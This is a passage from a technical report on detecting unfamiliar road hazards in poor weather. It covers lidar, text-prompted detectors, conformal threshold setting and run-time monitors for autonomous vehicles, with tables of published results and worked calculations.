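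Lidar provides its own light, so it works in darkness, while stereo needs enough light and contrast to match points between the images. Fog degrades both, but the laser pulse loses more light than the image does because it crosses the fog twice. Droplets, snowflakes and spray can also cause false points in the lidar data. Wet roads can reflect the pulse away from the sensor, which makes the road surface harder to estimate.

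Errors in the road estimate also cause false alarms. If the estimated slope is wrong by half a degree, the road 50 metres ahead appears 0.44 metres too high or too low. The system then detects bare asphalt as an obstacle if the road appears too high, and can miss the mattress if it appears too low. Steam, blowing leaves and plastic bags also look like solid objects to a system that uses only shape.

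Published tests help little in estimating these failures for unknown road hazards. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) analyses five camera datasets for marking anomalies but only one 3D dataset. DriveOSS does not separate its results by weather, and its methods classify points instead of looking for raised objects. A fog chamber test would be more direct, because the tester can measure the distance at which the system first detects a mattress at each fog density.

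### Choosing a method

A shape-based check is the most useful addition for a vehicle that already has lidar, because developers do not have to predict what might fall onto the road. For a vehicle with only cameras, training an "unknown" class has the best evidence from real obstacles, though the developer would need to reduce the false boxes. The two approaches also work well together, because the detector can recognise a plastic bag that appears solid in the lidar data, and the lidar can find an object that the detector misses.

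If a camera system and a lidar each miss 30% of hazards in fog, the share that both miss could be as high as 30%, because thick fog and long distances make both fail on the same objects. An assessor should not calculate this share by multiplying the separate miss rates, which would give 9%. The developer has to test the combined system on the same hazards.

| Option | Can it find an object without a box? | Evidence in degraded images | False alarms to expect | When to choose it |
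|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on existing boxes | No | Little for boxes | Rare classes, parts of familiar objects, and cars whose scores fall in fog | The developer cannot retrain the detector, or needs a cheap check on wrong labels |
| Training an "unknown" class | Yes | Some bad-weather images in the tests, but no separate results | About one false box for every correct one on RoadObstacle21, and more on other sets | The vehicle relies on cameras and the developer can retrain the detector |
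| Training to suppress false labels | No, and it removes some existing boxes | No separate results | Fewer than before | Another component already finds obstacles |
| Pixel maps turned into objects | Yes, except where the map is too coarse or labels the object as road | Several tests, mostly on synthetic images, with results that vary by model | Small patches on unusual road surfaces, in changed weather and on rare classes | The vehicle has computing power to spare and the detector must stay unchanged |
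| Lidar or stereo | Yes, if the object is high enough and close enough | Physical limits are clear, but recall for unknown hazards is poorly measured | Spray, snow, steam, plastic bags and errors in the road estimate | The vehicle has the sensors, and missing a solid object is the main concern |

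## Detecting objects from text prompts

A text-prompted, or "open-vocabulary", detector takes its list of classes as text at run time, so a developer can add "mattress" without retraining it. These detectors can find many objects that an ordinary detector misses, but the results depend heavily on which words the developer chooses.

### How the detector matches regions to words

A text encoder, a neural network trained on language, turns each class name into a list of numbers. An image network turns each region of the image into another list. Training on captioned images and labelled boxes makes the two lists similar when the words describe the region. The detector scores each region by its similarity to each class name and reports the region if its highest score is above the confidence threshold.

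Suppose a region containing a mattress scores 0.12 for "car", 0.10 for "traffic cone" and 0.55 for "mattress", and the detection threshold is 0.30. If the developer listed only "car" and "traffic cone", the detector misses the mattress. Adding "mattress" to the list produces a box. Adding "sofa" instead might also produce a box around the mattress, labeled "sofa".

Some detectors use the text prompt before they propose any boxes. Grounding DINO, for example, uses it to select the image features from which it builds its boxes (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*). A mattress that matches no prompt may therefore never get a candidate box.

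Text-prompted detectors get their class list at run time instead of during training, but someone still has to think of the objects and write the list. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a hand-written list of road anomalies for OWL-ViT, another text-prompted detector, that includes "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles".

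Some systems don't need the user to write the prompts. In its "prompt-free" mode, the detector YOLOE compares objects with a fixed built-in vocabulary, as *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) explains, so the user relies on a list written by the detector's makers. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, describes the hazards in a scene. A language model then extracts the objects from the description and ranks them by danger. No one has to list the hazards in advance, but a hazard that the vision-language model misses still goes unnamed.

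The simplest way to cover hazards that nobody has named is a generic prompt such as "object" or "obstacle".

### The case for text prompts

A developer who learns of a new hazard can add its name to a text-prompted detector's prompt the same day. These detectors also perform well on real obstacles because their training data is broad. Mütze and colleagues tested them on 179 images from the Lost and Found dataset, each with one labelled obstacle. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 154 obstacles, while a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO found 37. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65 for Grounding DINO and 0.02 for the Faster R-CNN.

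*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) compares SAM3, a text-prompted model, with the fixed-class detector Co-DETR on example images taken in poor conditions. SAM3 performed better overall, and Co-DETR detected no vehicles on an unlit highway. However, SAM3 detected a nonexistent vehicle in fog. The comparison covers only a few examples with familiar classes, and the paper uses SAM3 to label images offline, so it provides little evidence about whether SAM3 can detect unusual objects such as mattresses or run fast enough in a moving car.

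The results on Lost and Found depend strongly on the prompt:

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 154 found, 1,888 false | 22 found, 0 false |
| "object . animal . person" | 167 found, 2,540 false | 84 found, 561 false |
| "object on the street" | 162 found, 2,033 false | 133 found, 197 false |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 found, 1,562 false | 9 found, 1 false |
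| "something on the street" | 100 found, 2,400 false | 40 found, 71 false |

YOLO-World missed 170 of the 179 obstacles when prompted with "obstacle on the street", even though that phrase seems a natural choice for a vehicle. The prompt "object" worked well for Grounding DINO but badly for YOLO-World, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that works for one detector will work for another.

Grounding DINO produced 1,888 false boxes, or about ten per image. Some of them are probably on parked cars and other real objects that this dataset does not label, but a planner could not brake for all the rest. The test also included only obstacles of at least 3,000 pixels. With the camera from the earlier examples, a mattress covers that many pixels only within about 19 metres.

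Mütze and colleagues then painted objects into copies of the same street scenes at random positions. Grounding DINO had blind spots, areas of the road where it repeatedly missed objects, even when every object was a robot. The blind spots moved when the scene, the prompt or the detector changed. A test that always places the mattress in the same position could therefore miss them.

### Robust Onion: clean and corrupted images

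*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of text-prompted detector on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. The three main corruptions were pixelation, motion blur, and turbulence, which imitates the shimmer of hot air. Pixelation shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. At severity 3, it shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height, which removes most fine detail.

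Their main measure, relative robustness, is the share of a detector's clean-image score that remains under a single corruption, or rPC computed for that corruption alone. The table gives its range across the versions of each detector on COCO.

| Detector | Kept under pixelation | Kept under turbulence | Kept under motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 14–27% | 18–32% | 54–63% |
| RegionCLIP | 35–64% | 14–43% | 48–70% |
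| GLIP | 47–67% | 30–51% | 59–70% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | 58–71% | 37–54% | 64–73% |
| FIBER | 62–63% | 47–50% | 68–70% |
| GLEE-Lite | 50–54% | 27–29% | 58–62% |
| GLEE-Plus | 69–82% | 53–64% | 71–84% |
| GLEE-Pro | 84–88% | 51–54% | 73–78% |

The largest YOLO-World model's mAP fell from 47.5 to 12.6 under pixelation, while the best GLEE-Pro model's fell only from 62.0 to 52.8. This matters for driving because YOLO-World was designed for speed, which makes it one of the easier models to run in a vehicle. A developer cannot choose a detector from its pixelation score alone, because the gap between the two models was much smaller under motion blur, and GLEE-Plus roughly matched or beat GLEE-Pro under turbulence.

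The table leaves out three versions of FIBER retrained on descriptive phrases, which scored only 15.5 to 22.7 on clean images.

### What made the difference

The backbone mattered most. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their accuracy even when the rest of the design differed. GLEE gives the clearest comparison because its versions share a framework and training procedure. GLEE-Lite has a convolutional backbone, while GLEE-Plus and GLEE-Pro have large transformers. Robustness under pixelation correlated much more strongly with model size (0.68) than with the amount of training data (0.35). The backbone also made a large difference in tests of fixed-class detectors.

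Pathak and colleagues plotted the features of clean and pixelated images at several depths of the backbone. The two groups were well separated in the early layers and overlapped more in the later ones, which suggests that pixelation does the most damage in the early layers. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they don't measure the damage precisely.

Small objects lost the most accuracy. COCO counts an object as small if it covers no more than 32 × 32 pixels. The mattress from the earlier examples falls below that size beyond about 33 metres. Detectors also did well on images with one or two objects but worse on images with more, so they may do worse on busy streets. Datasets with large, isolated objects can therefore overstate a detector's robustness. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 such datasets, detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy under heavy pixelation, nearly twice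 the share they kept on COCO.

Changing the prompt's wording did little to offset image degradation. Pathak and colleagues rewrote captions to mention the low resolution, and GLIP's results barely changed. They also compared specific class names with broader ones such as "vehicles" and concluded that the choice had limited impact. But relative robustness still differed by an average of 0.14 under pixelation, and they excluded five of the 13 datasets because accuracy was close to zero. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that adding words such as "low-resolution" or "foggy" to a prompt will not compensate for a degraded image.

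### Real driving images and a proposed remedy

Pathak and colleagues used these findings to adapt GLIP to driving. Their method, NN & TK0, leaves the original detector unchanged and adds two small trainable parts to the backbone. TK0 adds a grid of learned values to the features at each layer, and NN passes information between layers. Together, the two parts have 2.41 million parameters to train, compared with 232 million for the whole detector.

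The training data was BDD100K, which includes rain, snow and fog, and the tests on other datasets involved no further training. The Foggy Cityscapes test used the fog density with 150 m visibility, and Virtual KITTI 2 contains computer-generated road scenes. In the BDD100K column, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while the other columns give the stricter average of scores over a range of IoU thresholds.

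| GLIP version | BDD100K | DAWN | Foggy Cityscapes | Virtual KITTI 2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4 | 33.8 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 46.6 |
| Fully retrained | 66.4 | 36.0 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 3.0 |
| NN & TK0 | 55.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 33.4 |

The method did slightly better than full retraining on the two bad-weather datasets while training far fewer parameters. However, much of the gain may come from learning what road scenes look like. On BDD100K, the score rose by 23.4 points in partly cloudy weather and 18.9 in fog, so the method did not help more in worse conditions. On DAWN's real fog images, the score rose by only 1.4 points.

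The COCO column matters most for hazards outside the driving classes. Full retraining on road images cut GLIP's score on everyday objects from 46.6 to 3.0. The retrained model still accepted any word as a prompt but could no longer find most of what the words described. Even NN & TK0 lowered the COCO score by 13 points. The original model's results may no longer apply after retraining, so an assessor should test the version that will run in the vehicle.

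*Robust Onion* does not measure how well a detector finds road hazards that its prompts don't name. Its main tests use everyday photos and the class names of COCO and LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, so the detector always receives the right word for each object. Its driving tests cover classes such as cars, people and bicycles. The ACDC-41 results in the section on degraded images include unusual objects in bad weather, but they measure how accurately pixels are segmented, not how well objects are detected.

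### Scoring the whole scene for hazards

A vision-language model can also judge a whole scene without drawing any boxes. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to compare each image with six hazard descriptions, such as "road debris on the street", and five normal ones, such as "a clear lane ahead":

hazard score = highest similarity to a hazard description − highest similarity to a normal one

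A positive score means "hazard". If the two similarities are 0.26 and 0.24, the score is 0.02, and a small change in either can reverse the result.

Richards applied seven synthetic corruptions at five severities to 2,000 BDD100K images. The table shows the share of all images for which the result changed.

| Corruption | Result changed | Hazard to normal | Normal to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
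| Occlusion | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Blur and darkness mostly removed hazard warnings, while covering part of the image mostly added them. A single stability figure would not show this difference. The images have no hazard labels, so the test shows only that the score changed. Some of the lost warnings may have been false alarms on the clean image.

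For some corruptions, the size of the change in CLIP's image features was also a poor predictor of the change in the hazard score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71 for JPEG compression but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for occlusion, so a small change in the features does not guarantee a stable warning.

### A vision-language observer

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a larger vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, alongside the main driving software. The model classifies the scene as "Normal" or "Anomaly" once or twice a second, and the vehicle switches to a fail-safe mode if the output is "Anomaly".

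Runwal and colleagues reduced the time per answer from about 25 seconds to half a second on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 11 metres in half a second. In their video test, the model received five frames covering five seconds, with a new set starting every two seconds. If a hazard appeared just after one set ended, the answer could therefore take almost 2.5 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel about 55 metres.

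On clips from a British hazard perception test for learner drivers, the model caught 77% of the hazards, but it also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases. Compressing its weights to a 4-bit format called NF4 saved only 0.05 seconds and cut recall to 11%. The same format had worked well on still images, so an assessor needs results for the exact compressed model and input type that the vehicle will use.

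For still images, the normal examples came from Cityscapes and the anomalies from RDD2022, a collection of photos of damaged roads. Runwal and colleagues warn that the two sets come from different cameras, so FCDD, an older anomaly detector they trained for comparison, could learn to tell the cameras apart without learning anything about road damage. They say this explains FCDD's near-perfect AUROC.

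Cosmos found 47% of the damaged roads, and 83% of its alarms were correct. That precision depends on how common anomalies are, and 79% of the images showed one. Cosmos also flagged 168 of the 447 normal images. At the same error rates, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct if one image in a hundred showed an anomaly. Runwal and colleagues say the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall reaches their target of 90%. They did not measure its performance in fog, rain or snow.

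### A test protocol for prompts

The developer should hand over the exact wording of every prompt, the thresholds and the model version before the test. Otherwise someone could easily try several prompts and report only the best one. The assessor should then test all the prompts together. Adding "animal" and "person" to the prompt "object" helped Grounding DINO find 13 more obstacles in the Lost and Found test, but it also added 652 false boxes.

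*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) measures prompt sensitivity by testing four detectors with wordings that mean the same thing, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". The table shows the average difference in AP (at an IoU of at least 0.5) between the best and worst wording for each class.

| Detector | COCO images | LVIS images |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 23.4 points | 29.9 points |
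| OWL-ViT | 19.8 points | 12.2 points |
| YOLO-World | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| OWLv2 | 5.4 points | 5.1 points |

The gap grows with the number of wordings, so an assessor should use the same number for every detector. Grounding DINO's gap on COCO fell from 23.4 points with about six wordings per class to 9.5 points with two random wordings. For each hazard, the assessor could choose five equivalent wordings in advance and report the average and lowest recall on both clear and degraded images, at the threshold the vehicle will use.

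Combining the boxes from several wordings of a prompt sometimes helps. One method raised OWL-ViT's AP on COCO from 62.6 to 67.0, but lowered OWLv2's AP on LVIS from 71.6 to 69.2. The method runs the detector once per wording, so five wordings take about five times as much computing as one.

A longer prompt list can cause more false alarms. Thakur and Singhal prompted OWL-ViT to find objects that were absent from 100 images, and it returned about 66 boxes per 1,000 queries. At that rate, a list of 90 absent hazards would produce about six false boxes per image. Testers should therefore count the false alarms per image that the complete list produces on ordinary driving images, then repeat the count in each kind of bad weather.

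Finally, the test should include hazards that are not on the prompt list. People who have not seen the list should choose the objects. The tester can then sort them into three groups: objects with an exact name on the list, objects covered only by a broader word such as "animal", and objects covered only by a generic prompt or by nothing. Recall should be reported separately for each group, because overall recall depends on how many objects fall into each. For example, a detector that finds 80% of named hazards and 30% of unnamed ones has an overall recall of 75% if 90% of the test objects are named, but 55% if only half are.

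## Setting thresholds and monitoring the detector on the road

Developers usually choose a confidence threshold on clear images, but in fog the same threshold can discard boxes the planner needs. They can instead set a limit on missed objects and use a statistical method called conformal risk control to choose a threshold that meets it. The vehicle can also carry a run-time monitor, which checks during the drive whether the detector's output can be trusted. Both methods help with familiar objects in bad weather, but neither gives much protection against an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, that the detector never boxed.

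### From a miss budget to a threshold

The tester needs n labelled calibration images and a budget α, the largest average share of missed objects that the developer will accept. For each image, the loss at threshold τ is the share of its labelled objects that have no matching box scoring at least τ. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, so the loss can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. If R is the average loss over the calibration images, the rule is to take the highest threshold for which:

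n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

With n = 100 and α = 0.20, multiplying both sides by 101 gives 100R + 1 ≤ 20.2, so R may be at most 0.192. Here is an invented calibration with 100 images:

| Threshold | Average loss R | Left side of the rule | Within the 0.20 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.260 | 0.267 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.218 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.195 | 0.203 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.188 | Yes |

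The tester would choose 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 fails even though its average loss is below the budget, because the rule adds a margin for the small sample. The margin shrinks as n grows, so R may be at most 0.16 with 20 images and at most 0.1992 with 1,000.

The margin comes from the proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Suppose the tester also had the labels for the next image on the road and chose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 images within α. If each of the n + 1 images was equally likely to be the one on the road, the expected loss on that image would equal the average, so it would also be within α. The tester doesn't know the new image's loss, so they assume the worst possible value, 1, which adds 1/(n+1) to the average. This assumption can only lower the threshold, and the detector never misses more at a lower threshold.

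The result limits the average share of objects missed per image. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average runs over the choice of calibration images as well as the test image, so an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold at which the detector misses more than 20% on average. The average also gives every image the same weight, however many objects it contains. If the detector finds the only car in each of nine images but misses all 20 pedestrians in a tenth, the average is only 10%, although the detector has missed 20 of 29 objects. An assessor should therefore also ask what share of all objects the detector missed and how the tester counted images with no objects, since counting them as 0% missed lowers the average.

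### When the weather changes

The proof requires the calibration images and the test image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of observing them. This holds when every image is drawn at random from the same pool, but not when the threshold was calibrated on clear days and the car drives into fog.

Mixing some foggy images into the calibration set helps only partly, because the threshold then limits the average loss across all images, not the loss in fog. If 80% of the images are clear and 20% are foggy, a threshold that misses 15% of objects in clear air and 40% in fog has an average loss of 20%. A vehicle that sees the same mix of weather over a year would meet a 20% limit for the year, but would miss 40% of objects throughout an hour of fog.

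Taylor and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each kind of weather. They used YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on COCO, without retraining it, and set a 20% budget. They repeatedly split the DAWN images at random into calibration and test halves.

| Test images | Images used for calibration | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four conditions pooled | 25.1% | Not reported |
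| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | The same condition | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

The pooled threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 splits, so the failure did not depend on one particular split. Separate thresholds stayed within the budget everywhere, but at night they produced 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, that is more than a thousand false alarms a second, which would make the output useless to a planner. Some of those boxes may contain real objects that nobody labelled, but surely not most of them.

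Between 11% and 18% of the labelled objects never got a matching box, even with the threshold at 0.001, so no threshold could hold misses to 10%. The vehicle also has to know the weather to pick the right threshold, and the team's attempts to estimate it from the camera did not single out fog. A developer would need a visibility sensor or some other source of weather information.

Another option is to weight the calibration images by how closely they resemble current conditions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) reports that in a simulation with sudden changes, this weighting lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a 20% target. The guarantee then includes a penalty for how much current conditions differ from those in the calibration images, and its size is unknown on the road.

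### Putting a price on a missed object

Setting a miss budget leaves the number of false alarms to chance. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a setting λ, the number of false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of containing a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is cheaper when:

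p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the vehicle keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. The threshold falls to 10% with λ = 9 and to 1% with λ = 99. Developers commonly pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal importance. This treats a missed object as no worse than about 1.8 false alarms, which few people would accept if the object were a pedestrian.

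An ensemble of decision trees estimates p from each box's score, size, position and surroundings, and from some of the detector's internal outputs. The team fitted it on 21,831 training frames from BDD100K. On that dataset's validation images, the estimates had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, they were too low. Of the boxes with estimates near 9.1%, the cutoff for λ = 10, 17% were real. The vehicle would therefore discard some boxes in fog that the developer meant to keep.

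The team has finished the per-weather thresholds, the fitted model and these calibration checks. It still plans to run the full comparison with other methods and to apply conformal risk control to λ, which would restore a limit on misses in each kind of weather. Until the team applies that control, the λ setting balances two penalties but does not guarantee any limit on the miss rate.

### The guarantee leaves out unlabelled hazards

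The loss, like the scores in the tests on familiar classes, counts only labelled objects, so missing an unlabelled mattress does not change it. A developer can therefore truthfully claim a guaranteed miss rate below 20% for a detector that misses every mattress.

A tester could label unlisted hazards in the calibration images and count each one as found if any box covers it. That would give a real limit for hazards like those in the images. But hazards on the road aren't drawn at random from the objects a tester thought to photograph, so exchangeability is doubtful. Also, in the invented example from the section on clear images, 38 of 50 hazards beyond 60 metres had no box. If lowering the threshold doesn't produce boxes for most of them, no threshold can meet a 20% budget at that range.

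The vehicle therefore needs some warning that the detector is out of its depth. The available monitors differ in what they respond to.

### Is the image degraded?

A detector's own confidence is a poor warning sign because a badly degraded image may produce no boxes, and therefore no confidence scores. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) assess the image separately from the boxes. They add a small network that combines features from several layers of the detector into one vector for the whole image.

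The network learns to produce similar lists of numbers for different photographs degraded by the same chain of effects, such as blur followed by noise, and dissimilar lists for images with different chains. Some degraded images are also cropped and enlarged, which removes detail, and the network learns to separate these from the originals. This training teaches it to sort images by damage instead of content. An image's score is the distance, measured by angle, between its list and the average list for clean images. The method requires no labels for detector failures, leaves the detector unchanged, and adds 0.67 milliseconds per image.

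The table shows COCO results for one version, built on the YOLOv10-m detector. The last row uses a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Degraded images missed | 26% | 20% | 21% | 12% | 9% |

The best score based on a detector's own confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.78 at severity 5. The new monitor also worked on five other datasets without retraining.

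Results were worse on real weather. For dense fog, the AUROC was 0.77 on the Seeing Through Fog dataset and 0.91 on another. These rose to 0.82 and 0.97 when Becker and colleagues added synthetic weather to the training. For light snow, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.51, no better than guessing, to 0.81. The main weather tests used only images with strong, visible weather, so they provide little evidence about drizzle or thin mist.

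The monitor also failed to detect darkening until it was severe. Its AUROC stayed near 0.50, no better than chance, for the first four of five darkening steps and jumped to 0.98 at the fifth. A vehicle driving into dusk might therefore get no warning until the image was very dark. Light spatter was nearly as hard to detect.

The better the monitor separated a type of damage from clean images, the more that damage tended to hurt the detector, with a rank correlation of 0.85 over 120 combinations of effect and severity. But these results are averages over many images, and Becker and colleagues warn that the score does not predict whether the detector will fail on a particular image. For example, a sharp, clean photograph of a mattress should raise no alarm, even if the detector misses the mattress.

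### Is the image unlike the training data?

A broader monitor flags any unfamiliar image, whether the cause is weather or an object. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision foundation model, a network trained on a very large and varied image collection, to turn each image into a list of numbers. As in the fog monitor from the tests on Foggy Lost and Found, a second model estimates how common each list is among the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when a list is rare. The monitor works without access to the detector, which helps when another company supplies the detector.

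The best combination modelled numbers from Grounding DINO's image network with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple bell curve so that software can calculate how common each point is. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, with clear images from ACDC added for the ACDC tests. FPR95 here uses the reversed definition, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts.

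| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Lost and Found, real obstacles | 16% |
| Cityscapes with painted-in objects | 2% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light setting | 36% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense setting | 0% |
| ACDC, rain | 35% |
| ACDC, other three conditions | 2–8% |

These results are far better than those for energy and maximum logit, which accepted at least 60% of the Lost and Found images. The same type of network trained only on ImageNet accepted 44%, so the foundation model's broader training probably helps with objects.

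The 16% doesn't show that the monitor can find road hazards, because the monitor may have responded to the change of location rather than to the obstacles. Lost and Found and Cityscapes show different places, and a small obstacle changes only a tiny part of the image. Running the monitor on Lost and Found scenes with the obstacles removed would show whether the obstacles made a difference. The painted-in objects are a better test because the streets come from Cityscapes, though the image generator may leave traces that the monitor detects.

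The monitor also accepted almost no images from an Indian driving dataset. Some of the images showed unfamiliar objects, but most of the traffic must have been ordinary for India. A mattress, a rainstorm or a new country could therefore trigger an alarm, and the planner would need to respond differently to each.

Keser and colleagues did find some connection between the monitor's scores and segmentation errors. A segmentation model had a mean IoU of 43.6 on all the Indian images and 49.4 on the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar. But a vehicle cannot ignore three out of every four frames, and a threshold set on Cityscapes would have rejected nearly all the Indian images.

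The earlier fog monitor missed most light fog, and the 36% in the table suggests that better features reduce this problem without removing it.

### Has the detector missed something?

The most useful alarm for a planner would go off when the detector has missed an object that matters. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor directly to predict when a detector misses people. They ran a YOLOv8 detector on 64,115 COCO images and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed anyone in it. They trained the monitor on 90% of these images and used the rest to set the alarm threshold.

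One branch of the monitor turns the detector's internal features, refined with information from the foundation model DINO, into a vector of 64 numbers, and another does the same for DINO's features alone. Training makes the two vectors point in nearly the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. Two random 64-number vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so the designers expect a very strange image to raise an alarm by default.

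They set the threshold to flag 5% of the safe validation images and measured recall for people in the images that the monitor accepted:

| Test images | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Photos in rain, snow or fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average over six unusual kinds of image | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The gain is large on ordinary COCO images, where three methods that look for unusual features reached only about 65%, barely better than having no monitor. This is strong evidence that an alarm for unusual images is a poor substitute for an alarm for missed objects. But the gain shrinks to five points in bad weather. The paper concludes that recall is also 85% on unfamiliar kinds of image, but its own results contradict this.

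A monitor that rejects images can raise the detector's recall on the accepted images without finding any more people. Suppose a detector finds 64 of 100 people, and the monitor rejects images containing 50 of them, of whom the detector had found 22. Recall on the accepted images is then 42 of 50, or 84%, but the 28 people missed in the rejected images remain undetected. The 84% measures how far the planner can rely on the detector when an image is accepted. An assessor also needs the share of images rejected, because a monitor can produce very high recall by rejecting almost all of them.

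Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tested the monitor only on people, so their results don't apply to hazards such as a mattress. Developers could train a similar monitor on missed road hazards if they had enough labelled examples, but, as with an "unknown" class, it might learn to recognize only the kinds in the training set and not missed hazards in general. The method also requires running DINO alongside the detector, and the paper does not measure the delay this adds.

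### Self-aware detectors

Taylor and colleagues report that Oksuz, Joy and Dokania combined several of these ideas in a 2023 "self-aware" detector, which could reject a whole image, give calibrated confidence scores and apply a separate threshold for each class. Oksuz and colleagues argued that testers should judge a detector at the threshold it will actually use. They trained theirs on nuImages and tested it on 45,000 images derived from BDD100K, some with added corruptions.

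Without the added corruptions, a Faster R-CNN version missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. The evaluation counted an object as found at an IoU of just 0.1, so poorly fitting boxes don't explain the misses. The thresholds were set on images like those in the training set, and they seem to have been far too strict for the new dataset. A planner relying only on these boxes would have received mostly correct detections, with no indication of the missed objects.

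Better calibration does not solve this. In another study that Taylor and colleagues describe, recalibrating the scores cut a calibration error on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made the boxes less accurate.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the vehicle responds to it. Zimmermann and colleagues mention handing the decision to a human operator or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe state such as a stop at the roadside. Becker and colleagues suggest taking the image again, correcting it in software or switching to another model. Neither paper tests any of these responses.

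Slowing down is usually the best first response, because it reduces the distance at which the detector has to find a hazard. The right speed follows from the distance at which the detector still finds hazards reliably. If the vehicle reacts within a second, it travels v metres in that time at a speed of v metres per second, then v² ÷ 2a metres while braking at a metres per second squared. The table gives the highest speed at which the total fits within the detection distance:

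| Hazards found reliably up to | Dry road (a = 6) | Slippery road (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 77 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 30 m | 50 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 15 m | 31 km/h | 25 km/h |

The monitor's score is too irregular to indicate detection distance. In tests by Becker and colleagues, it rose with each increase in severity for only 5 of 19 corruptions. A direct measurement of visibility, combined with recall figures for each fog density, is a sounder basis for a speed limit.

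If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation after a handover request, a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 222 metres in that time. A handover may be acceptable when fog thickens gradually, but it is too slow for a mattress 60 metres ahead. A remote operator of a driverless vehicle may also see only the same foggy camera image.

Stopping in lane in fog is dangerous because other drivers may see the vehicle too late. Pulling over is safer, but the vehicle must then find a clear place to stop using the same cameras whose images triggered the alarm. The developer should therefore design the vehicle to slow down early and keep lidar or radar available for the manoeuvre.

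### Alarms that go off in every fog

As with the vision-language observer, most alarms can be false when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of a vehicle's images are foggy, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the clear ones. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 190 foggy ones and 490 clear ones, so only 28% of the flagged images are foggy. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds on average. Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously because most are false.

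Requiring an alarm to persist for, say, two seconds before the system responds would filter out many brief alarms. At 80 km/h the vehicle travels 44 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable for an image-quality monitor, because fog seldom thickens so quickly, but it is far too long for a monitor meant to catch a missed pedestrian.

If the operational design domain includes fog, a monitor that correctly flags every foggy image will raise alarms in conditions where the vehicle is allowed to drive. An alarm has no effect if the vehicle carries on as before, so it should trigger a switch to settings the developer has tested for fog, such as a lower speed and a different confidence threshold. The vehicle should stop only when the fog exceeds the permitted limit. If it stops at every alarm, the developer has in practice excluded fog from the domain and should say so.

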